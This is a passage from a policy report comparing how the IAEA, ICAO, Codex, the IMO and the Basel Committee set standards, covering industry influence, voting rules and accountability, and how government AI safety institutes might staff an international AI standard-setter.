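The IAEA usually replies that each country decides for itself whether to use nuclear power, and that the agency helps those that do to use it safely. Yukiya Amano, its head from 2009 to 2019, often made this point. The agency has separate departments for nuclear energy and for safety, and it licenses no reactors, so it has less power to favour the industry than a national regulator has. A serious accident would also set back the technology it is supposed to promote.

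This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Both departments report to the same Director General, and the agency has recently been less neutral about whether countries should build reactors. In March 2024, it and Belgium hosted a summit to encourage the use of nuclear energy. The national regulators on the Commission on Safety Standards are a better safeguard, because most of them work for bodies that have no duty to promote anything.

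### Votes, information and staff

Industry can influence a standard through votes, information and staff who work on both sides. In intergovernmental bodies, companies formally have no vote. A government may still vote for what its companies want, especially if it owns part of them, as France, Germany and Spain do with Airbus. But it has to answer for that vote, and governments with no large manufacturer can vote the other way.

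State control does much less to reduce dependence on industry for information. CAEP's members could outvote the manufacturers but still had to ask them what an aircraft could achieve, much as AI safety institutes depend on developers for access to their models. State control also does not keep industry staff off national delegations, since each government chooses whom to send.

Defenders of industry involvement argue that regulators need companies' data. Fuel burn depends on engine and wing details that companies keep secret. Without this data, a committee could set a limit that no aircraft can meet or one that every aircraft passes. A government can also learn a great deal by hiring someone who has designed aircraft.

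A committee that draws on industry's expertise and one that industry has captured can look the same from outside, because both listen to industry and often agree with it. CAEP could help tell them apart by comparing the manufacturers' 2025 estimates with the aircraft they later build. Errors in both directions would suggest honest uncertainty, while companies that regularly beat their own estimates would have been understating what they could do. This comparison will become easier from 2028, when every new airliner must have a certified CO2 value.

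Independent estimates offer an earlier check. ICCT already models the fuel burn of most airliners without using the manufacturers' confidential figures, and CAEP could publish where ICCT's estimates differ from those figures. Comparing states could help show whether company employees influence their delegations' positions. If delegations that include them consistently prefer looser limits than delegations from similar countries without them, it would be hard to attribute the difference to expertise. Nobody outside CAEP can make this comparison while its members' positions stay secret.

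## Food and shipping standards at the Codex Alimentarius and the IMO

In ICAO's environment committee, the same members weigh the technical evidence and recommend the limit. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, divides these tasks between scientists and governments. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, does not divide them, but its members can change a treaty without each parliament having to ratify it again. States have the final vote in both Codex and the IMO.

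### From a scientific estimate to a food standard

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created Codex in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. In 2012 it had 184 member states plus the EU, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). Codex writes hygiene codes, labelling rules and limits on additives, pesticides and drug residues.

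The Codex process for a drug given to farm animals begins with the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists. They estimate an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. They use this estimate and data on how much meat people eat to propose a maximum residue limit for each part of the animal. A committee of government delegates reviews the proposal, and the full Commission, also made up of governments, adopts or rejects it. Codex does not decide whether farmers may use the drug.

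JECFA set the acceptable daily intake of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, at up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. It proposed a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for pork muscle, so someone who ate 300 grams of pork at that limit would take in 3 micrograms. The limits for liver and kidney are higher, at 40 and 90 micrograms per kilogram, but people eat much less of these organs.

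The result depends on the diet the scientists assume. JECFA's calculation left out lung, which some people in China eat. After reviewing Chinese data, JECFA saw no reason to change its limits but noted that lung might need a separate limit, according to a US government paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012).

### How trade law backs a voluntary standard

Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has given them legal weight. The agreement treats them as the international benchmark for food safety. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is lawful. A country may set a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification. The EU's presumption of conformity for toys works in a similar way, except that it protects firms rather than governments.

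If a country bans pork with any trace of ractopamine, an exporting country can complain to the WTO, and the importer must then produce a risk assessment that supports the ban. If the importer loses and keeps the ban anyway, the WTO can let the exporter raise tariffs on the importer's goods. The EU lost such a case over hormone-treated beef in 1998 and kept its ban, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. Under trade law, a government can therefore keep food rules that depart from a Codex standard, but doing so can be expensive.

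This link gives governments more reason to fight over the wording of a standard. One that passes by a single vote may carry the same weight in a trade dispute as one that every member supported. In a 2002 case about the labelling of tinned sardines, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standard does not have to be adopted by consensus. The case fell under a different WTO agreement, but Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, saw good reasons to extend the ruling to food safety.

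### The ractopamine vote of 2012

The United States approved ractopamine for pigs in 1999, and by 2012 some 27 countries allowed residues of it in meat. The EU had banned growth promoters, and meat from animals treated with them, since 1996, according to the Council of the European Union (2012). JECFA assessed the drug in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and kept its recommended limits. The proposal to adopt them then stayed at the last of Codex's eight steps for two years. A mediating group looked for a compromise, but the EU complained of irregularities in how it worked, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011) recorded.

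At the Commission's meeting in Rome in July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), delegates voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, then 68 to 64 to hold the vote, and finally 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. If one government had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have been a tie. WHO reported the same final count, with seven abstentions.

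The United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines supported the limits, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012). China, India and Russia joined the EU in opposing them. Because the ballot was secret, these lists must rest on what delegations said openly. One argument for state control of standards is that governments have to answer for their decisions, but here a parliament could not check how its own government had voted.

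The American delegates saw this as a dispute between science and politics. In their view, JECFA had settled the science, apart from the question about lung, and the opposition came mainly from consumer concerns. The EU said that safety concerns remained. Its food safety authority had found too little data to propose any limit and could not rule out a risk to health, according to the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012).

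Two scientific bodies disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. But the EU's ban covers growth promoters in general and began 13 years before its authority published its opinion in 2009, so the opinion cannot have been the original reason for the ban. The American side had interests too, since its farmers used the drug and its meat industry expected the limits to help trade. Eight of the 24 people on the US delegation were non-governmental advisers.

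Separating the two tasks let anyone compare JECFA's findings with the vote, which made the disagreement easier to see but could not resolve it. A government cannot decide from a safe residue level alone whether to accept a drug whose purpose is leaner meat, or how much weight to give to animal welfare and consumers' wishes. Experts on AI could similarly estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but governments would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

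### Keeping the scientists independent

At the same meeting, the EU and others also tried to stop JECFA's scientists from assessing zilpaterol, another veterinary drug. They argued that the study would waste time and money because the EU would block any limit. FAO's lawyer advised that Codex had always put drugs that met its criteria on the list for assessment, and the Commission did the same with zilpaterol. If the Commission had refused, a large importer could have prevented an inconvenient finding by announcing in advance that it would ignore the result.

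Funding is another weak point. The United States and the EU jointly warned that the expert committees needed more money, and raised the possibility of getting some from non-government sources. Delegates recognised that any such money would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules on independence.

Most Codex decisions are far less contentious. The 2012 meeting also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 provisions on food additives. But a contested standard can take many years. Ractopamine took eight years from JECFA's first assessment, and the limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, had been stuck at the final step since 1995. Even the United States, which had just won the vote, said that voting should remain a rare exception to consensus.

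The vote had mixed effects on national rules. The EU reaffirmed its opposition, but in August 2012 Taiwan gave notice that it would allow some ractopamine in imported beef. The US government had been defending JECFA's limits to the Taiwanese public since at least March, so the new standard may not have been the deciding factor.

### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

The IMO's main safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and the current one in 1974. It sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships.

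The 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention was almost impossible to update because an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Most governments probably did not oppose the changes, but an amendment could fail simply because too few of them acted.

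The 1974 treaty instead uses tacit acceptance, as ICAO does, so parties that do not object to an amendment are treated as accepting it. Amendments to most of the technical chapters are blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten this to one. Blocking a change is harder at ICAO, where a majority of member states must disapprove.

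A change to the rules on free-fall lifeboats shows how amendments usually proceed. These boats slide off a ramp at the stern, and crews need a way to test the release system without launching the boat. The Maritime Safety Committee approved a draft in 2025, received no comments on it, and adopted it in May 2026. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee will deem the amendment accepted on 1 July 2027 unless enough governments object, and it will enter into force on 1 January 2028. SOLAS amendments normally take effect only once every four years, so a proposal that misses one date may have to wait for the next.

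### Flag states, port states and company delegates

The IMO has no enforcement powers. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, is responsible for certifying it and punishing breaches of IMO treaties. Owners can choose their flag state because some countries run open registries that accept foreign-owned ships.

In 2018 the anti-corruption group Transparency International examined how this affects the IMO. Climate Home News reported that half the world's ships were registered in Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas, which competed to offer the lowest taxes and regulatory costs. A flag state that enforces the rules strictly may therefore lose ships and their fees to one that does not. edie's *International Maritime Organisation ‘too slow’ on emissions strategy* reported that the same five states supplied 43.5% of the IMO's funding from members. Each has one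 vote, like every other member, but the tonnage rule gives them extra weight in blocking an amendment.

Port inspections make up for some of this. Officials in a foreign port normally accept a ship's certificates, but if they have "clear grounds" to believe that the ship does not match its papers, they can inspect it and keep it from sailing until it is safe. The owner of a dangerous ship may register it under a lenient flag, but it can still be inspected in the foreign ports where it unloads. Neighbours of a badly run nuclear plant have no similar opportunity to inspect it. The IMO has also conducted compulsory audits of its member states since 2016, according to its *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

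Transparency International also objected that governments may appoint shipping company employees to their delegations, where they can determine the government's position. InfluenceMap raised the same concern about ICAO. The figures on ships and funding show who has an interest in lenient rules and some means to pursue it, but not how often a company delegate changed a country's vote.

### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

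In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for cargo ships that sail with few or no people on board. According to the US Coast Guard (2026), the code has applied since 1 July 2026 to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but only where a government chooses to use it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as the result of almost a decade of discussions and trials.

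The code aims for the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship. Much of it sets goals for functions such as navigation and fire safety and leaves the technical solution open. But it requires that a human master remain responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from an office on land, and that the ship still comply with SOLAS.

The IMO now plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the code works in practice. It then plans to draft a compulsory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

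Some questions are hard to answer without experience. For example, a government may treat a remote control centre as part of the ship's bridge, which affects how watchkeeping rules apply to the people who work there. One delegation thought nobody yet knew enough about these centres to decide. Training rules will develop in three stages: general provisions in the voluntary code, guidance during the trial phase and binding standards later.

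The IAEA prefers to write a guide only after a technology has matured. ICAO adopted binding operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft and then had to consider postponing them. The IMO gives regulators a common text early, while mistakes are still fairly easy to correct.

Whether the trial phase works depends on the reports. The code took effect before the IMO had agreed what information to collect, because the working group ran out of time in May and the committee left the question for its December 2026 meeting. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and other delegations warned against making the reporting too burdensome. Companies that volunteer for a new safety code may also be more careful than the rest, so a good record in the trial phase would not prove that the code is strict enough for everyone.

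### The net-zero framework

Tacit acceptance has worked well for lifeboat rules, but the IMO's attempt to price greenhouse gas emissions shows that it can work less well when the stakes are much higher.

International shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO set a target of net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft "net-zero framework" that would have amended MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. The draft combined a fuel standard with charges for ships that missed it. Formal adoption required a two-thirds majority of the parties to the relevant annex, according to the Liberian ship registry LISCR, and the committee was to vote that October.

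The United States opposed the plan and threatened port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, Bloomberg (2025) reported. It also proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance for this amendment, so that governments would have to opt in after the vote. This change would have brought back the rule under which every SOLAS amendment between 1966 and 1973 failed. Many states supported the proposal, while others insisted on the usual procedure, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025).

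Supporters had reason to doubt that they could win convincingly. The Maritime Executive pointed out that even after a successful vote, countries with half the world's tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing. On 17 October 2025 the committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The engine industry association CIMAC reported that China and India voted for the delay and that Greece and Cyprus, which had backed the framework in April, abstained.

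The year's delay did not produce agreement. A working group ended without a text, and several delegations argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not cover compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that it could if the parties decided to allow it. When the committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it did not vote on the framework. It agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027.

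| | Draft of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets | Two tiers, with figures for 2028 to 2035 | One tier at first, splitting into two later; figures still to be negotiated |
| Ships that miss the target | Pay into a fund, at $380 per tonne of CO2 for missing the looser tier | May be able to invest in clean shipping projects instead |
| Entry into force | March 2027 | 2029 |
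| Ships start to comply | 2028 | January 2030 |

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that the investment option, proposed by a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, could let companies earn a return on money they owe for breaching the targets. Tonga feared that the new outline only postponed the main arguments to the next meeting.

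The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He thought a forced decision could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable because flag states would have to do much of that work. Switzerland gave up its nuclear amendment for a similar reason. But waiting has already taken two years, and the resulting text is weaker in several respects and still has no assured majority.

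Tacit acceptance shortens the time between adoption and entry into force, generally to 18–24 months according to the IMO, but governments must first vote to adopt the amendment. The procedure also seems to depend on governments having no strong objections. When a rule threatened to cost some of them a lot of money, they attacked both the rule and the procedure.

The shipping industry was not the main obstacle in this case. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed that governments had not reached a final agreement. Its members must choose fuels for their next ships, and they would rather pay one global charge than several regional ones for the same emissions.

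## Bank rules at the Basel Committee and the question of accountability

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works without a treaty, but banks across most of the world follow its rules. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created it in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses. It now has 45 members, all central banks or banking supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, one criterion for admission is how important a country's banks are to international financial stability.

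Each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the institution. The officials generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus. For major decisions they seek the endorsement of the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS), which is largely made up of their bosses.

Under the charter, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members have only promised to put the standards into their own rules by an agreed date, and they may adopt stricter ones. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a scholarly chapter, notes that the Committee is not legally an international organisation. It is still an intergovernmental standard-setter because public authorities approve its standards, but many of those authorities are central banks that the law deliberately shields from elected governments.

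### What a capital ratio measures

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Committee compares capital with the bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies, which counts in full, and €100 million to home buyers, which counts at 50%. It also owns €50 million of its government's bonds, which count as zero. Its risk-weighted assets are €150 million, so with €12 million of capital its capital ratio is 8%, the minimum under Basel I, the Committee's first agreement, of 1988. If it then writes off €3 million of company loans, its capital falls to €9 million and its risk-weighted assets to €147 million. The ratio drops to 6.1%, and the bank has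 to raise capital or shrink.

The risk weights matter as much as the minimum ratio. If mortgages had been weighted at 35%, the same bank would have started with a ratio of 8.9% with no extra capital.

### Why countries without a seat adopted the rules

The scholarly chapter describes the Committee's standards as widely implemented in non-member countries too. One reason is that banks do business abroad. When a Kenyan bank wants to open a branch in London, British officials will want to know how well Kenya supervises it, and a familiar ratio makes that easier to judge. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries' banking supervision against principles the Committee wrote. The standards also give small regulators a ready-made set of rules, as the IAEA does for countries new to nuclear power.

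In *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues examined eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They found that governments and regulators often adopted Basel rules to reassure foreign investors or keep up with their peers, even where the rules suited local banks poorly.

### Basel III from the 2008 crisis to national law

In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and governments spent heavily to keep other banks open. Many of those banks had met the Committee's minimum ratio. In December 2010 the Committee published Basel III, which raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It also added a buffer of 2.5%. Members were to phase in these requirements between 2013 and 2019.

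The Committee agreed the final part in December 2017. Large banks may calculate some risk weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to build optimistic ones. The new rule limits the benefit by eventually requiring a bank's risk-weighted assets to equal at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would produce. If the standard weights give €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank has to use €72.5 million. At a ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 million of capital instead of €4.8 million.

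The Committee first set a start date of January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all missed the new date.

| | Most of the final part | Rules on trading losses |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's date | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| EU | January 2025 | Postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | January 2027, or January 2028 for banks' own models |
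| United States | No final rule by 1 December 2026 | No final rule by 1 December 2026 |

In 2023, American regulators proposed a version of the Basel rules that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks. A softer 2024 plan would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, the regulators rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new version would cut requirements by about 5%, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026).

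A cut to American requirements does not necessarily breach the Basel standard, because Basel sets minimums and some American rules were already stricter. But Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the US proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress only that the final rules would come shortly.

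The American delay affected other members. Britain postponed its own start to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. In May 2026 the European Commission was planning permanent changes to the rules on trading losses, to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

GHOS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) is more positive, reporting that about 75% of member jurisdictions had applied the outstanding standards by March 2026 or would do so shortly. That figure counts the United States and Luxembourg equally and includes jurisdictions that had not yet applied the standards.

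Since 2012, officials from other members have compared each member's rules with the Basel Committee's standards, and the Committee publishes the grades. In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because EU legislators had exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption and suffered no penalty. An airline from a country with poor ICAO results can lose routes, but few regulators would shut out the EU's banks over a bad grade.

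### The cryptoasset standard

The Committee published its first proposal for a rule on cryptoassets, such as bitcoin, in June 2021 and the final standard in December 2022. That was faster than ICAO, which usually takes two years.

The standard sorts cryptoassets into two groups. Group 1 contains digital versions of conventional assets and some stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Assets in this group must meet a list of conditions, and banks treat them much like the assets behind them. Any cryptoasset that fails a condition goes into Group 2, which the Basel Committee described in its second consultation as posing "additional and higher risks".

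Bitcoin falls into Group 2, where the usual risk weight is 1,250%. Ledger Insights' *Basel Committee proposes hefty capital requirements for bank crypto holdings* reported that the first proposal already included this figure. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank that buys €10 million of bitcoin needs €10 million of capital, compared with €800,000 for a company loan of the same size at a 100% risk weight. The law firm Skadden, in *Bank Capital Standards for Cryptoasset Exposures Under the Basel Framework* (2024), called the approach very cautious.

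Banks particularly disliked the treatment of permissionless blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can help run. In December 2023 the Basel Committee declined to let assets on these ledgers into Group 1. It acknowledged that technical solutions to many of the problems might develop rapidly, and asked for further evidence. In July 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) tightened the conditions for stablecoins and confirmed a start date of 1 January 2026, a year later than first planned.

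American regulators at first intended to apply the standard quickly, according to FedFin's *Bank Crypto Safety-and-Soundness Standards*. They took the opposite view after a change of president. A White House report in July 2025 rejected the 1,250% weight as "anti-innovation", according to the crypto data firm Kaiko. The next month, the futures industry association FIA (2025) and other trade bodies asked the Committee to pause the standard and consult again.

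CoinDesk's *Banks' Capital Rules When Holding Crypto Need to Be Reworked* (2025) reported that by November Bowman had called the rules "not very realistic" and the Bank of England had decided against applying them in their current form. The European Central Bank wanted to apply the standard first and review it afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *US Seeks Review of Basel Committee Rules on Banks’ Crypto Holdings*. The Committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, conceded that the rules needed a different approach. Six weeks before the standard's start date, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of it.

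Alves (2026) reports in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* that the review was still going on in late September 2026 and that the Committee had announced no specific changes. At the same meeting, the Committee decided to check whether its categories of operational loss still suit cyber-attacks and banks' use of AI. In May it had discussed how malicious use of frontier AI could change the speed and scale of attacks on banks (Basel Committee, 2026).

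### The charge against unelected experts

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that international organizations cannot be democratic, because citizens have too little control over decisions made so far from any election. That control is especially weak at the Basel Committee. Voters elect a parliament, which sets up an independent central bank, which sends an official to Basel to agree a text in private with dozens of others. If a parliament then wants to change one paragraph, it has to break a promise its central bank has already made.

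People in most countries lack even that indirect connection to the decision. Only 12 countries had seats on the Committee when it wrote Basel I, and 13 when it wrote Basel II. The Committee admitted no more until 2009. South Africa is still the only African member.

### National adoption as a check

Michael Barr and Geoffrey Miller answered part of this criticism in *Global Administrative Law: The View from Basel* (2006). A Basel rule takes effect only when a national authority adopts it. In the United States, adoption means publishing a proposal, taking comments and facing questions from Congress, which gives citizens a second chance to object.

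Barr later tested this argument in practice as the Federal Reserve official who led the 2023 proposal. Banks and members of Congress attacked the proposal, Barr offered a softer version, and Barr's successor replaced it. Something similar happened to the cryptoasset standard after a new president opposed it. The EU's exemption for derivatives also shows that elected legislators can depart from a Basel text. So the claim that parliaments can hardly alter the rules is wrong for large members.

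National adoption is a weaker defence of the system as a whole. The objectors who got their way were largely banks, which raises the same worry about industry influence as ICAO's emission limits. National adoption also provides accountability only to voters at home, although a failing American bank can hurt people in countries that had no part in loosening its rules. Small non-members have the least say in the Basel rules and also the least practical freedom to change them, because they may fear how investors will react if they reject a rule, even though they are legally free to do so.

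### Consultation, reasons and review

Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart proposed a different remedy in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They argued that global regulators already behave somewhat like national agencies and should therefore accept similar duties to be open, hear the people affected, give reasons and let someone review their decisions, all of which they could do without elections.

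The Committee meets some of these duties fairly well. Its charter requires public consultation on every standard, normally for 90 days, and it publishes the comments unless the sender asks for confidentiality. The Basel Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* explains that it also meets interested parties. It consulted on the cryptoasset standard twice before adopting it and again before amending it. Its reasons for keeping permissionless blockchains out of Group 1 are public, so anyone can challenge them.

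Still, the consultations changed details, such as the test for stablecoins, and left the 1,250% weight in place. The Committee agreed to a faster review only after the American and British authorities had refused to apply the standard. It says the market had changed, and stablecoins had indeed grown a great deal since 2022. The refusals and the market changes probably both mattered, but a critic without a central bank's backing would be right to doubt that a well-argued letter achieves as much. Writing such a letter also takes people who understand risk weights, and depositors' groups employ very few of them, while banks employ many.

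The Basel Committee's standards get almost no independent review. No court can annul them, and the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) is too close to the Committee to act as an outside judge. The Committee publishes its decisions but not which member argued for what, so a parliament can't check how its central bank negotiated the final part of Basel III. Publishing members' positions would allow that check without giving anyone a veto, though officials might compromise less readily.

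### Judging the Committee by its results

Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes between legitimacy based on citizens' participation and legitimacy based on solving their problems. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) argues that a global body can deserve support without being democratic if democratic states continue to consent to it, it does no serious injustice and it achieves more than the feasible alternatives. They also require it to give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

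Basel III has produced fairly good results. The common equity ratio of large international banks rose from roughly 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later, and the Committee's 2022 evaluation found that banks had become more resilient. This evidence is limited because the evaluators were judging their own work and some national regulators would have raised requirements anyway. In March 2023 Credit Suisse needed a rescue even though it met its capital requirements. Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month, but American regulators had exempted it from some Basel rules, so its failure is better evidence of incomplete adoption than of weak standards.

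The cryptoasset standard is much harder to judge this way. FedFin noted that regulators believed the crypto crashes of 2022 had not harmed the wider financial system because banks held so little crypto. The final standard came out after those crashes, so it could not have protected the system, although supervisors' earlier caution might have. If banks now stay away from stablecoins, nobody will be able to measure the losses they avoided or the useful services they never offered. Governments have to decide whom to trust with the rules for a new technology before there are any results to judge.

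Good average results would not settle the question of representation either, because a rule can make the world's largest banks safer while making loans scarcer in a country where it fits badly. Regulators from such countries are the most likely to notice the problem, but most of them do not sit on the Basel Committee.

### What a seat costs a poorer state

Poorer states have a stronger formal voice at the IAEA, ICAO and Codex than at the Basel Committee, but using it takes money and staff. States normally pay their own way to the IAEA's review committees, and more than half of the transport committee's members missed one meeting in 2024. A seat on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission means paying a specialist to attend months of meetings a year, and African governments fill few of the seats. Codex gives each country one vote, but about 40 member states took no part in the 2012 ballot on ractopamine,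 which was decided by two votes. FAO and WHO have run a trust fund since 2003 to help poorer countries take part in Codex, but it can cover travel costs more easily than it can remedy a shortage of toxicologists. Money would help less at Basel, where non-members can discuss proposals early in the Basel Consultative Group or observe some working groups but have no part in the consensus unless the Committee admits them. Having small banks makes admission less likely.

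## Government AI safety institutes as a source of experts and standards

Poorer states struggle to staff international committees on food or banking. For frontier AI, even rich governments may have too few experts to send, because the companies that build the models employ most of them. An intergovernmental standard-setter would probably have to recruit from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced models. Britain created its institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar organisations (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

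### Staff, budgets and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

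| Body | Size | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary, often before release |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year | Voluntary, often before release |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials | Legal power to test models on the EU market |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Voluntary |
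| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutes, launched in 2025 | No known legal power |

The Chinese association is made up of universities and state-backed laboratories and has mainly represented them in talks abroad. Counting its members' researchers as government testers would exaggerate its size.

A developer can be far larger than any of these bodies. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, whose stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million. The British institute's job advertisements that year offered at most £145,000 (a little under $200,000). Some people accept such a pay cut for public service or early access to new models, but a government can't count on hundreds of people doing so.

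Nuclear regulators are also much bigger than AI safety institutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had almost 3,000 staff in 2024 and a budget of more than $900 million, about 90 times CAISI's. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of that budget. The US government has many reactor safety experts to choose from when the IAEA needs an American one.

### How many experts a standards committee needs

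A regulator doesn't need as many experts as the industry it oversees. A company that wants a reactor licence must produce the evidence that its design is safe, and the regulator's staff only have to judge it. AI safety institutes have a harder job because most of them can't require developers to produce such evidence, so they have to run their own tests or rely on what developers choose to share.

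Writing a standard also takes fewer people than inspecting an industry. The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has 19 members. ICAO finds people to write its standards even though many states are short of aviation inspectors. The British institute could probably staff much of an AI drafting group by itself.

A group of experts from the safety institutes would draw on very few countries. A committee with 40 government seats might have five or six members who had tested an unreleased frontier model, and the rest would have to trust them. Those few would also have to leave their testing work for meetings, which is a much greater loss to an institute with 100 staff than to a regulator with 3,000. So governments have enough experts to draft a standard, but probably not enough for most states to review it independently.

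### What the institutes have achieved

The British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. A government minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another minister told Parliament that its tests have found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers have reason to praise their own institute, but developers probably wouldn't keep giving it early access if its staff found nothing useful.

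The institute's tests do not give it control over what companies release. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that they had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that talks on further policy were under way.

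In April 2026, CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

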